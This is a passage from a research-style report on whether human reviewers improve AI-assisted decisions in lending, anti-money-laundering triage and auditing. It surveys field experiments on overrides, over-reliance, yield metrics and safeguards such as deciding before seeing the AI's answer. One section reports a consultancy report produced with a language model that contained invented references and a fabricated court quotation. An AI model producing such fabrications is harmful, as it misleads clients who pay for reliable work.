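None of these features alone explained more than about 2.4% of the variation between loans, so a manager couldn't use the table to predict which of an officer's decisions would go wrong.

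In July 2024 the company, which had judged its officers mainly on how many loans they approved, began giving equal weight to how many of their recent loans had defaulted. Sharing a province with the borrower had lowered results by 1.6 points in the first half of the year, but by only 0.3 in the second. The benefit of news of family support rose from 0.2 points to 0.8.

But officers did even worse with borrowers who had other loans, and they began to do worse during the busiest hours, which they had not done before. Chen and colleagues think officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended on the quality of their decisions. If so, holding reviewers responsible for results can lead to more harmful overrides as well as more useful ones. The company also separated its lending and sales departments around this time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

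### Refused applicants leave no record

A bank can judge an officer's approvals by whether the borrowers repay, but it has no such evidence about her refusals. This is the selective-outcome problem, in which the decision itself determines whether there is an outcome to judge it by.

Suppose an officer overrides the AI on 100 loan applications, approving 50 that it would have refused and refusing 50 that it would have approved. Two years later, the bank can see that ten of the 50 applicants she approved defaulted, but it can't see how many of the 50 she refused would have. Its records would be the same whether she turned away 40 good customers and ten who would have defaulted, or ten good customers and 40 who would have defaulted.

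The problem can also make the AI less accurate. Suppose the officer approves applicants with a lawsuit on record only if a phone call shows the dispute is over. Nearly all of these borrowers repay. If the bank retrains its model on those loans, the model will learn that lawsuits are harmless, because applicants with ongoing lawsuits never got a loan.

Randomly assigning applications to officers, as at Chen's company, partly solves this problem because strict and lenient officers then get similar applicants. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications each, a strict officer approves 600, of which 30 default, and a lenient one approves 700, of which 50 default. The lenient officer's extra 100 loans led to 20 extra defaults, so about 20% of borderline applicants would fail to repay. This works only if the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. It also can't be used to estimate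 the default rate among applicants both would refuse. To learn that, the bank would have to approve a few of them at random and accept the losses.

The car lender in Jansen's study randomly assigned applications to the machine or to underwriters, and each then decided which ones to refuse. Profit per loan shows which of them made better loans, but not how many good borrowers each turned away.

Chen and colleagues argue that the missing records don't affect their comparison of the officers with the AI. The officers rarely refused a loan that the AI had approved, so nearly all the missing applicants are people both would have refused, and the officers and the AI performed the same on them. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to compare the two. But the data omit every case in which an officer over-relied on the AI by following its wrong advice to refuse a good applicant.

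### Giving lenders more room to disagree

An experiment can give some lenders more freedom than others to adjust the AI's recommendations and then compare their results, which avoids having to estimate what the AI would have earned alone. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) did this in *Machine + Man* with 428 firms that offer trade credit, which lets business customers buy now and pay later. The firms used a platform whose AI scored each customer's risk and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the firms a slider that let lenders raise or lower the limit to reflect "your expertise and private information".

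The other half could still depart from the recommendation when deciding how much credit to give, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Firms with the slider increased their departures from the AI's limits by 18% more than firms without it. They raised some limits and lowered others, but the increases were much larger than the cuts.

Overall, the firms with the slider had customers who paid more reliably. The improvement came entirely from customers that were private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk for public companies or for private ones that used social media. The platform's AI could apparently get enough information from a customer's social media account to make up for lacking the supplier's knowledge.

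People seem to add most when the AI has little information, which fits Meehl's example of the broken leg. Costello's lenders did well with obscure borrowers, who have thin files. Chen's officers and Jansen's underwriters did badly with complicated borrowers, who may have many debts and accounts to weigh against one another.

Discretion had a different effect where several suppliers were competing for the same customer. Firms with the slider took on worse credit risks there, but their future orders rose by more. A supplier may sensibly accept some late payers to win more business. The AI predicted only whether customers would pay late, and anyone who judged these overrides on late payment alone would have counted them as mistakes, even if they made the supplier money.

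The experiment was short. Unlike a bank loan, trade credit lasts a few weeks or months and usually carries no stated interest. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

### Overrides that start from a contradiction

The results so far suggest that a few well-chosen overrides would be better than many. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. That is better than the average result in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

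Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Their corrections were most likely to be right when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or its recommendation. For instance, it might recommend refusing an applicant while listing mostly points in his favour. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too much.

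Showing evaluators the reasons for the AI's recommendations made their overrides more useful by changing which cases they disagreed about, although it hardly changed how often they disagreed. A bank that tracked only the override rate would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed more when they judged applications differently from the algorithm, but that these differences did not improve the final decisions. An officer who overrides an AI because she would have judged the application differently therefore has a weaker justification than one who has found a flaw in its reasoning. This could explain why experience didn't protect Chen's officers. One of them said that after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model".

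Most of the benefit went to good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without a significant rise in bad loans. Lu gives no figures for the size of the gain, so it is hard to say whether it would cover the cost of the evaluators. Lu and Zhang found similar evidence in a separate experiment at an Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Evaluators' decisions improved when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations.

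This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Hoong's finding that loan specialists did better when they saw a simplified risk score. But an officer can check each reason in a list against the file, which she can't do with a precise score.

### A banker's name makes advice more persuasive

Investment advice also involves the customer, who decides whether to follow what the banker and the AI have produced. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering customers investments in personal loans.

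They trained an AI on about a million past loans, using seven facts about each, and it predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's estimate of the risk, and said whether a typical customer should invest. They earned €10 for a correct recommendation in each of two randomly chosen cases. Because the loans were old ones, Yang and colleagues knew which had defaulted. (Even so, every borrower had already persuaded a lending platform to fund him, so refused applicants were missing here too.)

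The bankers moved towards the AI's estimates after seeing them but still reached a different recommendation in 30% of cases. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice, but with only 27 bankers, the result is roughly compatible with anything from an eight-point loss in accuracy to a two-point gain.

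By the same figures, the bankers disagreed with the AI in 30% of cases and lost three points of accuracy overall, so their overrides must have been right in about 13.5% of all cases and wrong in about 16.5%. About 45% of the overrides were therefore correct, which is close to chance and just under the half they needed to break even.

Yang and colleagues then offered advice to customers visiting two branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. One group received the AI's advice, and a second received advice from a banker working with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second, but the researchers presented it as the banker's alone.

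For four of the loans, the AI and the banker gave identical advice. Customers' final choices matched that advice 79% of the time when they thought it came from a banker working with an AI, and 68% of the time when they thought it came from the AI alone. The banker's involvement mattered more for riskier loans.

Customers followed the advice about equally often whether or not they knew the banker had used an AI, so they don't seem to have thought the combination of banker and AI was especially accurate. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable with advice when a person was involved.

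In this case the banker's involvement left customers better off, because seven of the ten recommendations were right. But it would also have made them more likely to follow bad advice. When a bank tells customers that an adviser has reviewed an AI's recommendation, they may trust it more even if the review has not made it more accurate. If the adviser relied too much on the AI, the customer may then do so too.

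### Harmful overrides leave more evidence than over-trust

The people in these studies often disagreed with their AI, and some of their disagreements were costly. These results better support the view that overriding does harm than the view that people stop checking. But the studies' methods make harmful overrides much easier to find than failures to check.

Chen's measure shows this most clearly. It compares the profit on an officer's terms with the profit on the AI's terms, so if she accepts the AI's terms exactly, her measured contribution is zero, whether she carefully checked a good recommendation or accepted a very bad one without looking. The measure can therefore record the harm from overriding a good recommendation but not from accepting a bad one. Applicants wrongly refused on the AI's recommendation aren't in the data at all.

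Jansen's underwriters had no AI recommendation to over-trust. Unlike most loan officers, Yang's bankers had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's estimate. They spent about ten minutes on the whole task. A bank could measure how often its officers accept an AI's mistakes by planting errors in ordinary files.

None of these studies follows the same officers for years. Chen and colleagues left out the second half of 2023 to give the officers time to get used to the AI, then studied a single year, and the company changed its bonus rules halfway through. Those officers had also learned to judge borrowers at other lenders before they worked with this AI. The company doesn't yet know how its reviews would change if it replaced them with people who had always had an AI's recommendation when judging applications.

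## Does human review improve compliance and audit decisions?

Researchers know less about human review in compliance than in lending, because a bank can see which borrowers default but may never learn which of its cleared alerts involved money launderers. The closest experiment tested IT security analysts rather than bank staff. When an AI wrongly rated an email harmless, the analysts missed far more threats than colleagues who worked without it. By contrast, auditors in the best-known audit experiment gave an AI's evidence too little weight.

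### How an alert becomes a report

Monitoring software raises an alert when a payment or customer matches a rule, such as one for repeated cash deposits just under a reporting limit, or gets a high risk score from a model. An analyst then makes a quick decision, which compliance teams call triage. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst can explain the alert as innocent, escalate it for deeper investigation or report it as suspicious. At many banks, a more senior colleague decides whether to file a suspicious-activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects reports from all the banks and passes useful ones to the police.

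*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes an AI system that ranks alerts about payments made by phone to help analysts review them. Each alert shows the three features that contributed most to its score and compares the account with its own behaviour over the previous 30 days. The paper's worked example allows 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, so one analyst can handle 18 alerts a day. If more alerts arrive than the team can read, which ones a person sees depends on the ranking.

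A language model can also write up the case. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), an AI looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, and explains each alert in a short narrative. Three analysts who used it for a month said the narratives made triage easier and showed them warning signs they might not normally monitor. An AI could even close the alerts it classifies as harmless, as a Microsoft product already does with emails that employees report as suspicious.

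### Why a good yield can be misleading

Compliance teams often judge a system by its yield, the share of alerts that prove worth pursuing. The system for finding money mules had a yield of more than 89%, compared with 61% under the old rules, and produced 302 alerts a month instead of 211. That works out to about 269 suspicious accounts a month instead of 129.

The analysts wasted less time on false alarms, but the yield doesn't measure how many mules the system missed. If the analysts decided which alerts were genuine, a persuasive narrative could also have raised the yield by making them accept more alerts.

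A bank that judges its analysts by yield, the share of their escalated alerts that involve real money laundering, could reward analysts who miss more of it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts involve real money laundering. A careful analyst escalates 60 alerts, including 16 of the 20, so his yield is 27% and he misses four real cases. A colleague escalates only the 20 alerts that the AI ranks highest, and ten of them are real, so his yield is 50% but he misses ten real cases.

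Even these yields depend on the bank knowing which escalated alerts were real. A suspicious-activity report records only a suspicion, and the authorities seldom tell the bank the outcome. The compliance team therefore gets little evidence of whether it was right to escalate an alert and almost none of whether it was right to clear one, so a fall in the share of real cases it catches is also hard to detect.

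### A Georgian bank's staff worked faster with AI

For the master's thesis *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 of the roughly 60 people in a Georgian bank's anti-money-laundering division. Each person did four tasks: reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching for bad press about a company, and checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account. Half used a chatbot for the contract and the press search, and the other half used it for the remaining two tasks.

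Tasks took an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 28.5 without. Accuracy was 83.9% with AI and 78.3% without, and the work needed about 0.7 corrections per task instead of 1.2. More experienced staff did not do significantly better or worse with the chatbot than their junior colleagues.

The time saving is large and plausible, particularly because two of the tasks involved foreign languages. The gain in accuracy is less certain. Bagashvili's statistical test compares each person's work with and without AI, but the two pieces of work come from different tasks. The test also treats 104 pairs of results as independent, although only 52 people took part. The thesis is also inconsistent about its design. According to the abstract, one group used AI and another worked by hand on five tasks, but according to the methods chapter, everyone worked both ways across four tasks.

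Staff who spent longer on a task with AI tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), but time made no significant difference when they worked by hand. Checking the chatbot's answers may have improved accuracy, but the figures don't show how people used the extra time. One participant complained that AI tools "sometimes lose context" and that their errors take extra effort to correct.

None of the tasks involved clearing an alert, and Bagashvili doesn't describe planting errors in the chatbot's answers or testing the chatbot alone. His results suggest that compliance staff work faster with AI, and perhaps slightly better. The results don't show whether the staff improved on what the AI would have produced alone.

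### Security analysts who accepted a false all-clear

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is a better test of over-reliance. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the AI he tested. The AI sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. The work resembles alert handling because most reports are false alarms and a missed threat does much more harm than a needless investigation.

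Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 real emails to judge. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation for every email, and learned that its "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second, starting with those the AI had labelled malicious, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

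The AI had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono added to each queue one malicious email that the AI labelled harmless and one harmless email that it labelled malicious. The table shows how often analysts were wrong about each kind of email. Analysts without AI judged the same kinds of email but did not see the AI's verdicts.

| Email | AI's verdict | Wrong with AI | Wrong without AI |
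|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |

When the AI wrongly marked a threat as safe, the share of threats that analysts missed nearly tripled, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Wrongly marking a safe email as malicious made no significant difference. About half of the analysts accepted the wrong "malicious" verdict, but analysts without AI did nearly as badly on the same emails. Bono therefore says that analysts weren't accepting the AI's "malicious" verdicts without checking them.

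Part of the increase in missed threats may have come from the order of the emails. Analysts with AI saw the wrongly cleared email among 19 harmless ones, after the five that the AI had flagged. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, so analysts might have missed more threats there even without the AI's verdict. Another group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, which could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's published comparison of error rates leaves that group out.

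Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that this makes sense because analysts are likely to agree with the AI anyway. With the AI's original verdicts, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute, and about 83% of that improvement came from not having to read the emails the AI had cleared.

But analysts using AI still caught 54% of the threats the AI had wrongly cleared. Suppose the AI labels 1,000 emails harmless and is wrong about 50 of them. By Bono's figures, analysts who reviewed all 1,000 would find 27 of the threats and raise about 133 false alarms. Their review would make the verdicts less accurate overall, but it would still be worth doing if a missed threat cost more than about five times as much as a false alarm, before counting the analysts' time. Many banks would put the cost of missing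 a money-laundering network at far more than five times the cost of a false alarm.

This is the strongest direct evidence that professionals who clear alerts can over-rely on AI, but it rests on one wrongly cleared email per analyst, in a single session with an unfamiliar tool. The analysts averaged less than a minute per email. A bank analyst who needs 20 minutes to check an alert would save more time by accepting the AI's answer, so might accept it more often, but nobody seems to have tested this.

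No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted AI errors are caught by anti-money-laundering analysts, fraud investigators or insurance claims staff. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* (Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2025) also says that few studies explore how compliance professionals interact with AI. It proposes a theory of how analysts' trust changes but doesn't test it. In *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, published in American Banker, Karataev (2026) argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. This is a reasonable opinion, but it isn't evidence of how often analysts fail to do so.

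### What European supervisors found

RegTech is software that helps firms follow regulations, for example by checking new customers or monitoring transactions. The most widely quoted figure on its misuse comes from the *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025). National supervisors report serious weaknesses at financial firms to EuReCA, an EBA database. According to the EBA, more than half of these reports indicate that misuse of RegTech caused serious compliance failures, "at least in part".

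The EBA's press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), makes a stronger claim by saying that over half of the serious failures in the database "involved" improper use, without the words "at least in part". The detailed report behind the Opinion gives the share of firms instead of failures. Over 2023 and 2024, supervisors found 277 serious weaknesses linked to RegTech, spread across more than half of the firms in the database. The database covers firms where a supervisor has already found something wrong, so none of these figures means that half of all firms misuse their software.

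They also don't show that half of the failures involved AI. RegTech includes simple rules and lists of names, and the EBA says that EU banks were mostly still testing general-purpose AI in autumn 2024. About 10% were testing it for uses such as anti-money-laundering work.

The EBA criticises firms' "unthinking use" of RegTech, but the problems it describes mostly concern how firms chose and supervised the software rather than over-trust by staff. Of the national authorities it surveyed, 55% saw a significant risk in outsourcing, 46% in automation without adequate safeguards and 36% in a lack of skills within firms. A third worried that firms hadn't tested their software properly or couldn't show that it worked.

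The EBA's evidence includes a review of a small number of financial technology firms. It found that the firms often had too few staff for the alerts their software produced, and that some staff didn't know enough to analyse them. These conditions could easily lead staff to accept whatever the software suggests, but the EBA didn't measure whether this happened.

Individual cases also suggest that a firm's systems can cause compliance failures. *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, a commentary by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes two British banks with gaps in their screening or monitoring software. Metro Bank's system failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £16.7 million. Starling Bank found in 2023 that for about six years it had checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions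 list. An analyst who carefully read every alert at either bank would still have missed these customers and payments, because the software had raised no alerts about them.

In a case more relevant to human review, the Dutch central bank fined the online bank Bunq €2.6 million in 2025 after finding that it had followed up poorly on alerts in 2021 and 2022. Bunq has reportedly objected to the fine. It is unclear from the commentary whether Bunq's staff trusted the software too much or were too few to investigate its alerts.

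Diaz and colleagues blame over-trust for Commonwealth Bank of Australia's failure to report more than 53,000 large transactions, saying that analysts assumed the system was reliable. But they also say that nobody was monitoring the deposit machines involved and that the bank hadn't carried out the necessary risk assessments. Even alert staff would have struggled to make up for those failures.

An English court case shows that people can also accept an alert too readily. Tonzip, a shipowner, refused to handle cargo for a Russian company because screening software had linked the company to someone under sanctions. The court found Tonzip's suspicion speculative because there was no evidence that this person controlled the company in practice. Tonzip hadn't properly considered relevant documents. Customers can lose access to banking when an analyst escalates every match, even though doing so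 may look careful.

### Auditors who discounted an AI's evidence

Auditors have to decide whether to believe a company's managers when other evidence contradicts them. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors demanded smaller corrections to the accounts when the contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI instead of a human specialist.

A 2019 draft of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, who had an average of four years' experience. They reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans that may go bad. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the allowance was too low and that the bank was overstating its earnings by $28 million as a result. All participants received the same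 evidence, but some read that it came from human specialists and others that it came from an AI.

The bank's method of updating the value of its borrowers' property also varied. In one version it applied market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts. The table shows the average correction that auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

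| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from a human specialist | Evidence from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Staff judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |

When the bank used market data, auditors proposed a correction that was 43% smaller if the contradictory evidence came from an AI. When the bank relied on staff judgement, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The effect of the bank's method on this gap is less certain. The researchers had excluded 29 people who gave wrong answers to questions about what they had read, and when they included those people, the interaction between the bank's method and the source of the evidence was no longer statistically significant.

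The auditors who discounted the AI trusted the client more. In the version with market data, the client bank had used only the two most optimistic of three property price indices, so its estimate looked objective but probably wasn't. A reviewer who is too sceptical of AI can therefore trust someone else too much.

According to the draft, regulators have also criticised auditors for giving too little weight to human specialists. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every week might respond differently. A later experiment by Ulla and Commerford, *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, found that auditors were more willing to rely on algorithms that learn, which suggests that their reluctance depends partly on the kind of AI.

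Whether human review improves decisions may also depend on how auditors feel about themselves. *Study* (Moone, 2026), an article for the University of Illinois's business school, describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest, then all worked through an audit case that included good advice based on AI. Those who had written about a weakness were more likely to discount the advice severely. In the second experiment, another group wrote about their journey to work as a neutral comparison. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

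Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) say in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, their own account of the research, that experienced auditors mainly resist how AI makes them feel. If so, a firm that tells its staff they urgently need "upskilling" could make them more defensive. But all the advice in these experiments was good, and an auditor who feels more confident might also accept bad advice more readily. A firm would need to test how auditors respond to both good and bad advice before trying to increase reliance on its AI.

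### Auditors who may accept too much

Other research suggests that auditors can be too impressed by a tool. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors' judgement varied with how sophisticated they thought a data analysis tool was. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences impressions of others that may be unrelated. The effect disappeared when a supervisor warned auditors that they had been paying too little attention to evidence of errors in the accounts.

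Older experiments found similar problems with simpler software. *AI Use in Auditing* (Seethamraju and Hecimovic, 2025) cites a 2011 study by Seow in which novices found more weaknesses in a company's controls when they had to explore for themselves than when they relied on a system. In a 2002 tax study by Masselli and colleagues, software prompts led novices to make worse decisions. More experienced accountants seem to have coped better with such prompts.

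Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly audit partners and managers at large firms, about current AI tools. They conclude that AI could give junior auditors an illusion of competence, because someone who can run the tool may believe she understands the audit. The firms generally let auditors choose whether to use a mature AI tool, but a manager who decides against it has to explain why. That could lead people to use the tool despite their doubts, much as a loan officer may accept a recommendation to avoid having to justify an override in writing. These findings are based on what interviewees think happens at their firms, and the study did not test junior auditors.

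Peecher and colleagues cite a survey by Caseware, which sells audit software, in which 88% of auditors said AI tools risked undermining professional judgement. These are opinions, so they can't show whether AI has made any audit worse. Large firms may not know whether it has. In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

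Experiments with generative AI in audit are only beginning. Their results may differ from earlier ones because a language model can write a whole explanation of why a client's estimate is reasonable, and the auditor has to notice what is wrong with it. Commerford's participants, by contrast, saw two conflicting figures and knew that at least one had to be wrong.

### A government report with invented references

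In 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by Deloitte Australia that contained unchecked AI errors. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed a computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, later noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

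Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model and repaid part of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. The work was consulting, not an audit of accounts, but the client was still paying for professional judgement it could rely on.

The public record doesn't show who reviewed the draft or how long they had. The reviewers may have trusted the AI too much, or they may not have known that it had written any of the text. Looking up each reference would have taken only a few minutes and was much easier than deciding whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans. Rudge could check the references because the report was public and he knew the subject. But when an analyst wrongly clears an alert, nobody outside the bank can read the file and notice the mistake.

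## Which safeguards keep reviewers' judgement working

If nobody outside the bank can find a wrongly cleared alert, the bank's own reviewers have to find it. A bank can try to help them by changing when they see the AI's advice, how much information it includes, which cases they receive or the conditions they work in. Researchers have tested all four kinds of change, but mostly in single sessions, so they know very little about whether the benefits last.

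### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A loan officer who opens a file and sees the AI's recommendation to approve can no longer find out what she would have decided without it. The bank could withhold the recommendation until she has thought about the case herself. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts the habit of accepting an answer straight away. Medicine has long used similar devices, such as making doctors name an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

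Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and with what. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing designs, they either answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

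When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so there is no sign here that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

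Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since people caught more of the AI's errors with forcing, they must have used its correct answers less. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with the ordinary designs. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also point out that forcing makes people follow correct advice less.

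That trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be right about 65% of the time with forcing and 69% without it. A bank might still accept the lower accuracy if a missed error cost it far more than a needless override.

Forcing also works better for people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions among these participants rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

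Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. De Jong describes an experiment with partial explanations, in which people engaged with the forcing when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise followed the AI. So forcing may help least with the files an analyst finds hardest. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

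Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether loan specialists saw the application or the AI's signal first, and found no systematic effect on their decisions. But the specialists saw the signal first in only about a tenth of cases, and they had no information that the AI lacked, so the study can't show how the order would affect a loan officer who had learned more by phoning the applicant.

The usual objection to forcing designs is that people find them slow and annoying. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the designs that reduce over-reliance most frustrating or cumbersome to use. But in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the forcing designs only slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) and were not significantly less willing to use them. People who liked or trusted their system more did worse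 when it was wrong, so a bank shouldn't choose between designs by asking staff which they prefer.

Habit may be a bigger problem than dislike. De Jong warns that people who see the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, as they do with computer warnings. An analyst who must enter a verdict before seeing the AI's could type "clear" every time. The bank could at least detect this, because deciding first leaves a record of each person's unaided verdict.

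### Showing reasons and evidence

An AI's explanation of its answer may help a reviewer find mistakes, but a fluent reason for a wrong answer can also persuade her to accept it. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people and, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If an AI says that a customer's salary explains his deposits, the explanation helps an analyst who can open the payslip with one click much more than one who has to trace forty deposits by hand.

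In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations and evidence together. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that could be opened on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of the AI's stated certainty, and the rest got no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

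People used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. But only 55–57% of people given an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. This did no measurable harm in the half-hour experiment, but over a year it could get an analyst used to reading the AI's account of the transactions instead of the transactions themselves.

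Nearly everyone in the experiment opened at least some of the evidence. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. The tasks differed, and the participants in this experiment had little else to do. A bank could still copy the layout cheaply by putting the relevant transactions beside each sentence of an AI summary.

Warnings are even easier to add, but less useful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from images, then see a language model's advice and answer again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. People sometimes grew more confident after wrongly following or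 rejecting the advice.

Reasons seem to help most when they give the reviewer something specific to test, such as the contradictions that helped Wang's loan evaluators correct their algorithm. *AI Watchdog* similarly describes people checking an AI's data analysis better when it listed its assumptions and intermediate goals in an editable form.

### Why a simpler score improved lending decisions

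Dreyfuss and Hoong call the simplified risk score that helped their loan specialists "calibrated coarsening". The full score was the AI's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying on time, and the simplified version showed only whether that estimate was above a threshold.

The specialists, all working in the United States, had an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice files, each specialist judged 50 real past applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The files gave the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in the job, and three credit scores. The AI had all of this information and more, and was trained on data from 300,000 past applicants.

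| What the specialist saw besides the file | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists without AI were hardly more accurate than if they had approved everybody, which would have been right 66% of the time. The exact score didn't help them significantly. They did best with the 50% threshold, which beat the exact score by 2.9 points after allowing for differences between the applications. They also decided about three seconds faster with the threshold than with the exact score.

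An invented example shows how hiding information can help. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying. The AI has already used everything in the file, so the officer should approve him. But she reads the file too, puts his chance at 35%, and treats her reading as separate evidence. If half of all applicants repay, she would combine two independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their odds:

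(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.81

Odds of 0.81 are a probability of 45%, so she refuses him. She has counted the weaknesses in his file twice, because the AI's score already reflected them. Now suppose she sees only that his score is above 50%, and that applicants in this group repay 80% of the time on average:

(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 2.15

That is a probability of 68%, so she approves him. The simpler message doesn't distinguish a score of 60% from one of 95%, but she should approve both applicants anyway.

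This works only if the threshold is the point at which the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving. With a threshold of 70%, the same applicant would fall into the lower group with much worse ones, and she would have more reason to refuse him. The right threshold was 50% here because correct approvals and correct refusals paid the same. A lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan. If a repaid loan earns G and a default costs L, lending pays when the chance of repayment is above

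L / (G + L)

If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, the threshold should be 80%. When asked to choose their own threshold, many of the specialists picked one above 50%, although their bonuses gave them no reason to.

The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, and they would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed it. Coarsening the score recovered only about a third of the accuracy they lost by misusing the exact one. It is therefore mainly useful to a lender that needs a person to make the decision even though the person adds no information.

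But an officer who phones the applicant and learns that his lawsuit is over needs to know whether the AI scored him at 49% or 5%, because the good news might be enough to change the decision at 49% but not at 5%. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows mathematically that simplified information can sometimes correct a person's bias without losing any of the information's value. But the bias is hardest to correct this way in the decisions where information is most valuable.

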